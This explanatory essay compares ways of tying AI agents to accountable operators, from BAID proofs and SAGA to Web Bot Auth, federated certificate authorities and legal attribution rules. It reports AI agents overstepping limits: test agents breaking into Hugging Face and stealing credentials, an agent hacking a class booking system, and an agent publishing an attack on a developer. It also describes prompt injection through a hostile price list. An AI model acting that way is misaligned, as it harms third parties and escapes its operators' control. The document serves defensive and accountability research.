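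1. A camera captures the operator's face, and software turns the image into a list of 128 numbers, *v*. The proof shows that *v* is close enough to the stored list *u*, meaning that (*v* · *u*) / (|*v*| |*u*|) is at least a chosen threshold. It reveals neither list.
2. The agent proves that its configuration matches the hash on the blockchain.
3. In each turn of work, the agent calls a language model, uses a tool and updates its records. It proves that the registered program carried out these steps correctly. Each proof includes a check of the previous one, so nobody can drop a turn or change the order.

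Lin and colleagues measured a prototype on a computer with an Apple M1 chip.

| Stage | Running the program | Making the proof | Size of the proof | Checking the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 9 ms | 15.0 s | 238 KB | 14 ms |
| Configuration | 13 ms | 31.4 s | 488 KB | 28 ms |
| First turn | 17 ms | 40.1 s | 737 KB | 43 ms |
| Second turn | 19 ms | 37.7 s | 987 KB | 74 ms |
| Third turn | 15 ms | 38.3 s | 1,236 KB | 93 ms |

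Port Ellery could check the final proof in under a tenth of a second, but Tarn's agent would need about 2 minutes and 42 seconds to prove a three-turn booking. Lin and colleagues accept this delay and recommend the method for high-security uses. Their appendix lists a constant proof size of 150 to 250 KB, but in the prototype the proof grew by about 250 KB at every stage. At that rate, the proof for a hundred-turn task would be about 25 MB.

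BAID helps most against stolen keys. A thief who has only the signing key can't run different code and pass it off as Tarn's, because the proof would not match the registered program. Its other guarantees depend on assumptions that are harder to accept.

The language model runs on another company's server, so BAID aims to prove only that the answer came over an encrypted connection from a named server, such as OpenAI's. It doesn't prove that the model worked correctly, so every proof would still be valid if the hostile price list misled the model.

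Even the proof of origin looks weaker than Lin and colleagues suggest. They assume that an attacker may control the agent's computer. Such an attacker could encrypt an invented answer that passes the checks, because both ends of an ordinary encrypted web connection hold the same session keys. Other systems for proving where web data came from use a third party to prevent this, but the protocol in *Binding Agent ID* does not include one.

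The face check has a similar gap. The proof shows that two lists of numbers match, but not that a camera produced one of them. The stored list is in the agent's configuration file, so an intruder who can read the file could submit a copy of the list as if it came from a new image. The check also suits a personal assistant better than a booking agent that works all night, and it can't be used when the registered user is an organization, such as the retailer's sales division in one of Lin and colleagues' examples.

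### New tools and substituted models

Zhou points out that BAID would not detect when an agent gains new abilities by connecting to tools while it runs, because the hash of its code stays the same. For example, an agent that Tarn registered to reserve cranes might later connect to a tool that makes payments.

Zhou proposes that an agent's certificate include a hash of the agent's complete list of tools, with their versions and permissions. Before granting access, the verifier hashes the current list. If the two hashes differ, it refuses access until a person or company authorises the change. In the simpler of Zhou's two versions, the whole check takes about 97 microseconds. But if a tool's code is secret, the hash covers only its public description, so a supplier can change what the tool does without changing the hash.

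To detect a substituted model, Zhou suggests that verifiers repeat some of the agent's past requests on the declared model and compare the answers. If a substitute answers differently on a share *ε* of requests, it passes *n* randomly chosen checks with probability (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. To catch a substitute with 95% probability, the port can therefore tolerate no *ε* above

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With a hundred checks, this is about 3%. A substitute that misbehaves only on the largest bookings could easily stay below that. Models also don't always give the same answer twice. Zhou compared nine models from seven providers and found a 5.8-fold difference in how consistently they repeated their answers, so with some models a different answer is poor evidence of substitution.

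### Logs and false reports of theft

Independent timestamps make it harder for Tarn to get out of a booking by falsely claiming that its key was stolen. Keeping the key in a chip also makes that claim less believable, because Tarn would have to argue that an intruder used its machine rather than that someone copied a file.

A log that both sides sign adds evidence. In Zhou's design, each record contains the agents' IDs and hashes of their certificates, the input and the output. It also contains the previous record's hash, as on Keybase, so neither Tarn nor the port can rewrite an entry undetected. The text itself stays private. In the crane dispute, an investigator could ask Tarn for the documents its agent had read and compare them with the hashes. If one was the price list with the hidden sentence, the investigator would know where the order came from. Zhou used this method to trace planted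 text through recorded attacks, but only after the harm had occurred.

The signatures on a log show that nobody has changed it since it was signed, but not that the entries were true when the agent wrote them. A hijacked agent can record a false input and sign it. Tarn can also claim to have lost the documents behind the hashes, and nobody can recover them from the hashes alone. The port's contract could treat missing documents as evidence against the party that should have kept them. Logs may also be incomplete for innocent reasons. Otsuka and colleagues note that when agents use tools through MCP, the records are scattered among the tools' own logs, with nothing to connect a call to the user's request.

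### Agents that sign nothing

All these methods require the agent to present a credential, and a harmful agent may not. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face rebuilt the sequence of events from more than 17,000 log entries, but its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, states that the company still did not know which model had driven the attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether it was affected. According to Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident only on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face already had. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, later reconstructed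 what the agents had done from about 1,300 transcripts and 70,000 messages, although some activity was missing and some entries were false.

An operator can also hide on purpose. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer software developer. According to an account quoted by Longterm Wiki, the agent's operator later came forward, but only anonymously. The operator had given the agent its own accounts and switched between models from several companies, so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing.

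Supporters of identity schemes can reply that nobody has to deal with an unsigned agent. This is a good answer for Port Ellery, because hauliers want to use its cranes and can telephone if its system rejects them. Banks, suppliers and companies that sell access to their software are in much the same position. In October 2025, Visa introduced a protocol for recognising trusted agents, and Fisher and McCormack report that it has more than a hundred partners.

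Refusing unsigned agents is much harder for a site that is open to the public. People don't sign their requests to read a page or post a comment, and an agent can use a browser as a person does. Fisher and McCormack cite researchers at ETH Zurich whose AI models solved all the reCAPTCHA puzzles that Google uses to keep programs out. To exclude unsigned agents, a forum would therefore have to demand signatures from everyone, and its human members would lose their anonymity. Open-source projects could ask strangers for credentials before accepting code, but that wouldn't have stopped MJ Rathbun from publishing on its own website.

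Refusing permission doesn't protect against a break-in, because the attacker exploits a flaw instead of asking. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got in through a malicious dataset and then collected working credentials. The systems that accepted those credentials would have treated the agents as authorised users.

### How the law attributes an agent's acts

An AI agent is not a legal person, so in law it can't be an agent in the way an employee or a broker can. For contracts, the law usually treats it as a tool of whoever uses it. This idea was already in the Model Law on Electronic Commerce, which UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, published in 1996 as a template for national laws. Under Article 13, a message counts as the sender's if it came from a system that the sender had programmed to operate automatically.

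Under the same article, Tarn can be held responsible for a thief's booking. If Tarn and Port Ellery have agreed on a way to check messages, and the port has applied it properly, the port may treat a message as Tarn's. The port can no longer do so once Tarn has told it that the message is not Tarn's and the port has had reasonable time to react. The UN Information Service (2024) counts more than a hundred jurisdictions with laws based on UNCITRAL's electronic commerce texts, but they did not all copy this rule. Under Australian law, a message binds its supposed sender only if that party sent or authorised it, unless the parties have agreed otherwise.

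UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, adopted in 2024, expressly covers systems whose behaviour is not deterministic. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. If they haven't, the law attributes an action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Under Article 8, the other party can't rely on an action if it knew or should have known that the user could not reasonably have expected it. If Tarn's agent ordered four hundred cranes for forty containers, the port could not simply charge Tarn for the order. These rules apply only in countries that enact them.

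A signature's value as evidence depends on how well the whole procedure works. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every American state has adopted, lets a party prove by any means who was behind an electronic record, including by showing that a security procedure was effective. Port Ellery would therefore want to show that Tarn's key was stored in a chip, that each agent had its own key and that the port had checked for revocations, while Tarn would want to show the opposite.

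Under agency law, a company may be bound by an employee's unauthorised deal if the company's own conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that the employee had authority. A court might reason the same way about an AI agent that exceeds its instructions. If Tarn publishes a key for bookings and has honoured earlier bookings, a secret spending limit might not protect it. A limit in the signed grant that the port received would protect Tarn much better.

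Fisher and McCormack call a cryptographic signature "legally meaningless" without a framework that defines who may sign and the consequences of signing. That is too strong where laws like these apply, but a contract agreed in advance would leave less to dispute. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for this purpose in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*.

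### Harm outside a contract

A signature is less decisive when the victim has no contract with the operator. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. A signature could have shown that the agent was his, but not whether he had been careless in using it.

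The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, examined such cases under English law in a July 2026 statement. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the group concluded England mostly doesn't need a special liability regime for AI. An employer can be liable for an employee's wrongs without being at fault, but the Taskforce does not extend this rule to AI, which has no legal personality. The victim usually has to show negligence. According to Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, a careless user will likely be liable for foreseeable harm, while the developer of a general-purpose model will likely not be liable for most unforeseeable uses.

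Criminal liability usually depends on what a person knew or intended. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that a human who knowingly exploited a previously unknown flaw to enter another organisation's systems would break the main American computer-crime statute, but that the answer is less clear when an agent does so unprompted. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) treats a company's potential liability under that statute as an open question after the July incidents.

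| Claim against Tarn | What the claimant or prosecutor must show | What the signature contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The booking binds Tarn, and Tarn broke it | Strong evidence of the first point |
| Negligence | Tarn owed a duty of care, was careless and caused foreseeable harm | A link between the act and Tarn, but not carelessness |
| Computer crime | Usually, that someone acted knowingly or intentionally | Little, unless a person approved the act with their own key |

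### From a name to a payment or a repair

It was public knowledge by late July whose agents had broken into Hugging Face, but Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, had no plans to sue. A victim may decide not to sue because it values its relationship with the operator, would find its losses hard to prove or thinks a lawsuit is too expensive. Identifying the operator lets the victim choose whether to sue, and the operator pays nothing if the victim doesn't.

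An operator that pays compensation may still leave the fault unfixed. Axios presents liability as a financial incentive to find and prevent risks before release, but the incentive depends on how many victims claim. Suppose a fault in Tarn's agent causes 40 false bookings a year, each costing a port €2,000, and that Tarn could prevent them for €50,000 a year. The ports lose €80,000 a year, which is more than prevention would cost. But if they claim for only a quarter of the bookings, Tarn pays €20,000 and saves money by not fixing the fault.

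Signatures could lead more ports to claim, because each could prove that its booking came from Tarn. Tarn would have a reason to make the repair once more than 25 of the 40 ports claimed successfully. Few ports would hire a foreign lawyer over €2,000, though, so they would need a cheaper way to settle disputes, such as arbitration or deductions from a deposit. They could also put pressure on Tarn without suing, by refusing its bookings until it repaired the agent.

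## Central, federated and hierarchical alternatives

Ports can refuse a badly run agent's bookings only if they recognise its operator, so someone has to track which keys belong to whom. PGP and Keybase leave most of this tracking to users. Most designs built for AI agents give it to a company, the domain name system or a group of organisations. These designs differ mainly in what Port Ellery has to accept as its root of trust before Tarn Freight's agent makes its first booking.

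### A provider that registers every agent

In *SAGA*, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) put a single company, the Provider, at the centre. If Tarn and the port both used it, a first contact would go like this:

1. Tarn shows the Provider who it is and registers its booking agent, including the agent's keys and network address.
2. Port Ellery registers its own agent and states which agents may contact it. If it wants new customers, it has to admit some agents it doesn't know.
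3. Tarn's agent asks the Provider for the port's agent. The Provider checks the port's policy and hands over the address and a one-time key.
4. The two agents use this key to agree on a shared secret. The port's agent then issues a token that expires at a set time and allows a limited number of requests.
5. Tarn's agent sends its booking with the token. The Provider takes no part in this exchange.

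Syros and colleagues also verified the protocol formally. They used software to prove that, in a mathematical model, an attacker who can read, block and alter every message still can't do certain things, such as learn a secret token. This is stronger evidence than tests, which can only cover the attacks that somebody thought of. But the proof applies only to the messages, not to whether the Provider checked Tarn's papers properly or whether an agent with a valid token will order the right number of cranes.

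If Tarn withdraws its agent, the Provider can immediately stop introducing it, but tokens that ports have already issued stay valid until they expire.

SAGA works well between strangers as long as both have registered with the same Provider. If Tarn had registered with a different one, the port would need a reason to trust that company too.

### Company login systems

Many companies already run something similar for their staff. A login server keeps a directory of employees and issues tokens that other services accept, usually under OAuth, a standard that lets a program use an account without its password. Microsoft and others now let customers add AI agents to the same directory. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of large companies' systems that found 144 non-human identities, such as scripts and service accounts, for every human one.

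Tarn's login server could give the booking agent a token that names the agent, the port and the permission to book. The port would check the server's signature only if someone there had already decided to accept tokens from Tarn's server, and nobody has done so before a first booking. The port could instead run its own login server and let new agents register automatically, which OAuth permits. But any program can get an ID this way, so the ID shows only that the same program has come back.

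Anyone who copies an ordinary OAuth token can use it. An extension published in 2023 ties each token to a key, so the agent must also sign its requests.

Otsuka and colleagues judge that OAuth handles one delegation well, such as from Tarn's head office to its booking agent, but has no way to trace authority through a chain of several agents. They reject SAML, an older login standard, because it assumes a person sitting at a browser. The OpenID Foundation has suggested asking the user to approve sensitive actions on a separate device, but people can't approve requests as fast as agents make them. Otsuka and colleagues also found that vendors' products use incompatible credentials, roots of trust and delegation rules, so an agent that works with one port's system may be unable to log in to another port's.

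### Signed descriptions and signed requests

A system for tying agents' keys to operators could use domain names as its root of trust, as the identifier method did:web does, without joining a separate trust scheme. In A2A, a protocol for messages between agents, an operator publishes an Agent Card, a file on its website that lists an agent's name, provider, skills and login method. Operators have been able to sign these cards since 2025.

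The signature shows that nobody has altered the card since its author signed it, which is useful if the port gets the card from a directory. But a swindler can sign a false card with a new key. The card may also supply the web address of that key, so the port has to check that the address belongs to Tarn. Otsuka and colleagues say the signatures protect only integrity, since A2A leaves identity and permission decisions to other protocols.

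An Agent Card also describes an agent that receives requests. Tarn's agent would read the port's card before booking, but the port would learn nothing about Tarn unless Tarn also published a card and mentioned it in the request.

Web Bot Auth works in the direction the port needs, from an agent's request to its operator's domain. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks and unwanted bots, developed it with others so that sites could recognise honest bots. Tarn publishes its agents' public keys in a file at a fixed address on tarnfreight.example. Each request from an agent carries that domain, a list of the parts of the request that the agent signed, the key's ID, an expiry time and the signature. The port fetches the file, finds the key and checks the signature. Visa's protocol for trusted agents builds on this method.

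In its basic form, the signature covers the port's web address but not the content of the booking. A rogue server that handled the request on its way could keep the signature and change forty containers to four hundred. The port should therefore require a signature that also covers the type of request, the full address and a hash of the booking, and refuse any request it has already received.

Lookalike and lapsed domains are as much a weakness here as with did:web. But the port can check a stranger within a second, and no provider learns that Tarn is doing business with the port.

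Many of these methods are going through the IETF, where a document's status is a good indication of how far others can rely on it. Anyone can post an individual draft, which expires after six months unless the author renews it. A working group that adopts a draft has agreed to work on it but may still change it completely.

| Document | What it would do for the port | Status |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP Message Signatures | Let agents sign chosen parts of a web request | Proposed standard since February 2024 |
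| Web Bot Auth | Tell the port where to find the sender's keys | The IETF formed a working group for it in 2025 |
| Client ID Metadata Document | Let an agent use a web address as its OAuth name, so it needn't register first | The OAuth working group adopted it in 2025 |
| WIMSE credentials | Identify a running program with a short-lived token | The WIMSE working group adopted the drafts |
| AIMS | Combine existing standards into one system for agents | Individual draft, with security sections still unwritten in April 2026 |
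| Agent Identity Registry System | Tie agents to security chips through a worldwide registry | Individual draft, and the version described earlier expired in November 2026 |

Otsuka and colleagues call WIMSE and the related SPIFFE system the most mature option for authentication, but neither specifies what a program is allowed to do. The AIMS draft is more ambitious but much less finished. The Linux Foundation has adopted the Agent Name Service, a proposed registry for finding and verifying agents.

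### A federation of certificate authorities

Companies that trade regularly could do without an outside authority. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) have each organisation run a certificate authority for its own agents. The organisations accept one another as equals, with no shared root above them. An authority may certify only its own organisation's agents, so an intruder at the customs broker Oster couldn't use Oster's authority to certify a false Tarn agent.

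The organisations must exchange their authorities' public keys before the first request, so Port Ellery still has to find out which key is Tarn's. The exchanges are also a lot of work. If 40 ports each dealt with the same 300 hauliers, they would need 12,000 exchanges, compared with 340 registrations at a central provider. An association could distribute everyone's keys in one list, but that list would be a shared root.

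Once Tarn and the port had exchanged keys, the port's system would check the agent's signature and certificate, then its configuration, and then each action it requested. Tarn's authority would record the approved model, tools and a hash of the standing instructions in the agent's identity token. Every request would carry a signed report of what the agent was currently running, and the port would compare that report with the token. Tarn's own computer would produce the report, so an intruder who controlled the computer could falsify it.

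Nguyen and Husain simulated eight organisations, each with five agents, on six software frameworks. They ran security tests on two of the organisations, using 14 attacks and five language models. Each attack had five wordings and three repetitions. Five judge models voted on whether the system had stopped each attack, and four of these judges were also among the models tested.

| Attack | Stopped with no defences | Stopped with all checks on |
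|---|---|---|
| An outsider without credentials sends a request | 20% | 100% |
| Someone replaces the agent's language model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone repeats an old transaction | 15% | 75% |
| One organisation tells another to change its records | 15% | 71% |
| Someone hides instructions in data the agent reads | 51% | 52% |
| One request combines private data from two offices | 31% | 32% |

Across all 14 attacks, the share stopped rose from 43% to 84%, while the success rate on ordinary tasks hardly changed (91% and 92%). The checks took about 174 microseconds per request. The overall percentages include some values that Nguyen and Husain inferred rather than tested. For the 11 attacks they tested at every stage, the share stopped rose from 40% to 80%.

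Without a check, the result depended on the model. Two models never resisted the hidden instructions, and another resisted them 93% of the time. The best argument for the checks is that they don't depend on a model. But they don't protect against hidden instructions like the one in the hostile price list.

The simulation left out much of what a federation would have to do. It ran in one process, so no signature crossed a network. It tested revoking a whole partner organisation but not an individual agent, and it had no key replacement, public certificate logs, security chips or means of spreading revocations. Its configuration check compared the agent about to answer with that agent's own approved settings. The more original idea is for the receiving organisation to check what the caller is running. That check is in software that Nguyen and Husain released separately and that did not produce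 the results.

The system lets an outside organisation read another's records but never write to them. Booking a crane adds an entry to the port's records, so Tarn could not use the system unless that rule changed.

### The Linux Foundation's trust graph

The most direct successor to the web of trust comes from LF Decentralized Trust, a branch of the Linux Foundation. LF Decentralized Trust's *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF* traces it to an October 2024 request by Jim Zemlin, the foundation's head, after the XZ Utils affair. Zemlin wanted developers to be able to prove that they were real people with real relationships, without a central identity database. PGP's web works only if everyone can see who has signed whose key, and people must sign keys by hand, which is hard to justify for hundreds of projects.

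In the new design, called a decentralised trust graph, when two developers meet, their software exchanges identifiers that they use only with each other. Each then signs a relationship credential for the other. A community such as the kernel project can issue membership credentials, which members can show to other projects. If the community issues each human at most one, the credential is also evidence that its holder is a distinct person. Zero-knowledge proofs are meant to let the holder prove this without revealing a name.

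Everyone in the graph has a decentralised identifier instead of a bare key, so they can replace their keys without losing their credentials. This would have helped Debian, whose developers had to collect new signatures when the project removed their short keys.

Tarn could take part too, since an AI agent may handle a member's credentials. A freight association could give Tarn a membership credential, and Port Ellery could accept it without knowing any other member, but the port would then rely on the association's admission checks. A relationship credential from Brack Line would show only that the two firms know each other.

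Limiting each person to one credential would make it harder for one operator to pose as many people. It might have exposed the accounts that pressed Lasse Collin to share control of XZ Utils, if one person ran them all. It would probably not have stopped Jia Tan, because an intelligence officer could get a credential too. Letting members hide their relationships would make it harder for outsiders to spot a ring of accounts that vouch only for one another. Ulrich and colleagues could identify PGP's hubs and tight clusters because the signatures were public.

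The designers tried the credentials at a one-day event for 200 people in early 2026. LF Decentralized Trust counted over 650 connections between people, while Affinidi, which wrote the app, counted 251 connections and 148 relationship credentials. Even if the higher count is right, the event only tested whether newcomers could use the app, because no impostors were trying to get in.

Senior kernel developers have taken an interest. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the best known, joined a February session on replacing the kernel's keyring, according to LF Decentralized Trust's *The First Person Linux Kernel Maintainer Verification Project* (2026). Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab reported that maintainers at a workshop recognised the approach's promise, but members of the lab had drafted the specification for relationship credentials. On the kernel developers' social network, Leemhuis quoted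 the plan, and another user asked whether it was just PGP's thirty-year-old idea. Leemhuis thought this was a good question but hadn't cared enough to look into it.

The project's backers presented the project in Prague on 7 October. In *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood*, Reed, Gore and Montgomery (2026) called the existing web of trust outdated and promised to demonstrate that the replacement was ready for kernel.org to adopt. The backers hoped that maintainers would review a working version at their own summit the next day. It is still unclear how the maintainers responded.

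### The case for and against a centre

People who distrust central systems worry first about exclusion. If every port relied on one provider, a haulier that the provider rejected would have no trade, whether the reason was fraud, an unpaid fee or a mistaken match on a sanctions list. A provider can also observe its users. SAGA's Provider doesn't read the bookings, but it learns which agents ask to contact which, and that could be enough to identify Tarn's customers. Customers also can't easily leave a provider that raises its prices if their credentials work nowhere else. When Zoom bought Keybase, the future of the service came to depend on Zoom's plans.

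A central system can also fail for everyone at once. A provider that works 99.9% of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year. A break-in is worse than an outage. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued false certificates for Google and many other sites, and somebody used them to spy on people in Iran. Everyone whose browser trusted DigiNotar was at risk, including people who had never heard of it.

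Defenders of central systems can also cite the DigiNotar case. Once the fraud was public, a handful of browser makers removed DigiNotar within days, which protected hundreds of millions of users without requiring them to understand the problem. The company went bankrupt within the month. When attackers flooded PGP's key servers, nobody had the power to stop them. A central body can also pay trained staff to check companies, whereas PGP relied on volunteers. It can revoke a credential for every port at the same time. It is also an identifiable organization, so a port that loses money through the body's carelessness can complain to a regulator or sue.

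This last advantage depends on the contract, because a provider that limits its liability to the price of a credential can be found but has little to lose.

Much of the dispute is about whether ports can replace a central issuer that behaves badly. Browser makers could drop the certificate authority DigiNotar because hundreds of others could serve its customers. A port that accepts three competing issuers gets most of the benefit of professional checks, and a haulier refused by one issuer can go to another. But a swindler can do the same, so the port is only as safe as the least careful issuer's checks.

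### The designs on the six tests

| Design | Can a stranger check it? | Costly to fake? | Ends promptly? | Survives a sale? | Covers sub-agents? | Leads to someone answerable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGP's web of trust | Only through introducers the port has rated | Depends on the introducers' care | When the port refreshes the key | No | Subkeys, without limits on their use | To a name and email address |
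| Keybase | Yes, if the port knows the account | No, accounts are cheap | At the port's next lookup | No | Devices with full control of the account | To an account |
| SAGA | Yes, with the same Provider | Depends on the Provider's checks | At once for new contacts, later for issued tokens | If someone tells the Provider | Each has to register | To a registered user |
| OAuth | If the port accepts the login server | Depends on who runs the server | When the token expires, or sooner if the port checks | If someone updates the directory | One step well, chains poorly | Usually to a company |
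| Signed web requests | Yes | No, domains are cheap | When the port fetches the keys again | No | If the operator publishes their keys | To whoever holds the domain |
| ATI | No, the parties exchange keys first | Depends on who checks new members | At once, if the news reaches the port | Not covered | Each needs a certificate | To an organisation |
| Trust graph | If the port accepts the community | Depends on the community's checks | When the community withdraws membership | New keys, but not a new owner | Not with limited grants | To a member, perhaps unnamed |

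Every design that handles faking and answerability better than Keybase does so because somebody checks the operator before the first booking. None can detect a sale that nobody reports. Sub-agents need a chain of grants, which an operator could add to most of these systems.

### A hybrid for the freight trade

The parts can be combined because they mostly cover different steps between the booking and the company. One arrangement would use a legal entity credential to identify Tarn, a public append-only log to record its keys, and short-lived grants to authorize its agents. References would count only as extra evidence.

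1. An accredited issuer checks Tarn and signs a credential that ties its registration number to its company key. Tarn keeps the private half of that key offline.
2. A freight association runs the log. Tarn records its company key there, along with the hash of the next one and the public key of its grant server. The log publishes a new root every minute, and the ports compare the roots they receive. Agents' keys stay out of the log, so rivals can't count Tarn's agents.
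3. The grant server gives each copy of the booking agent a grant that lasts ten minutes and covers cranes at Port Ellery for up to forty containers. The agent can pass narrower grants to its sub-agents.
4. The agent sends its booking with the grants, the company credential and a proof that the grant server's key is under the log's latest root. With 340 members, the proof needs nine hashes.
5. The port checks the signatures and compares the booking with every grant in the chain. All this should take a few milliseconds, provided that the port has already fetched the latest root and the list of revoked credentials.
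6. The port then decides how much to risk. Suppose an idle crew costs €20,000 and the port risks €5,000 on any identified newcomer. Tarn would have to deposit €15,000. If Brack Line vouches for Tarn, the port might waive the deposit, within a total limit for everyone Brack Line recommends.

When a thief steals a key, the damage after Tarn notices depends on which one it is.

| Stolen key | Tarn's response | How long the port may still accept it |
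|---|---|---|
| One agent's key | Stop renewing its grant | Up to ten minutes |
| The grant server's key | Remove it from the log | About a minute |
| The company key | Move to the next key, whose hash is already in the log | About a minute |

Removing the grant server's key also stops all three hundred copies until a new server issues fresh grants. Tarn could keep a second server ready, with its key already in the log.

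This arrangement would solve several problems that PGP and Keybase leave open. Tarn needs no introducer or social media account for its first booking. A swindler gains no credit by inventing a thousand helpers, because the port extends credit only to identified companies and caps what each introducer can add. Nobody can flood Tarn's record, since the log accepts entries only from the company they concern. Someone who steals Tarn's company key can't choose its replacement. Whoever runs the log can't hide a revocation from one port for long, since the ports compare roots.

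Other failures would remain. A shell company can obtain a genuine credential, so the port still needs the deposit. A hostile price list can still make Tarn's agent order unwanted cranes, although the grant would stop it from ordering four hundred. A thief can use a stolen key until Tarn notices. If Tarn sells its booking business and tells no one, the credential, the log and the grants will still name Tarn.

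The hybrid also depends on more organisations than either older scheme. If the log stops, ports must either refuse bookings or rely on an old root, which gives a thief more time. The issuer can refuse a company, and the association can refuse to record its key. Ports could reduce these risks by accepting several issuers and arranging for a second organisation to keep a copy of the log and take over if necessary.

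They would also need a rule for small operators. A self-employed haulier might find a company credential too expensive for two bookings a year. The port could instead accept a signed request from the haulier's domain and a deposit for the full €20,000, if the haulier can raise it.
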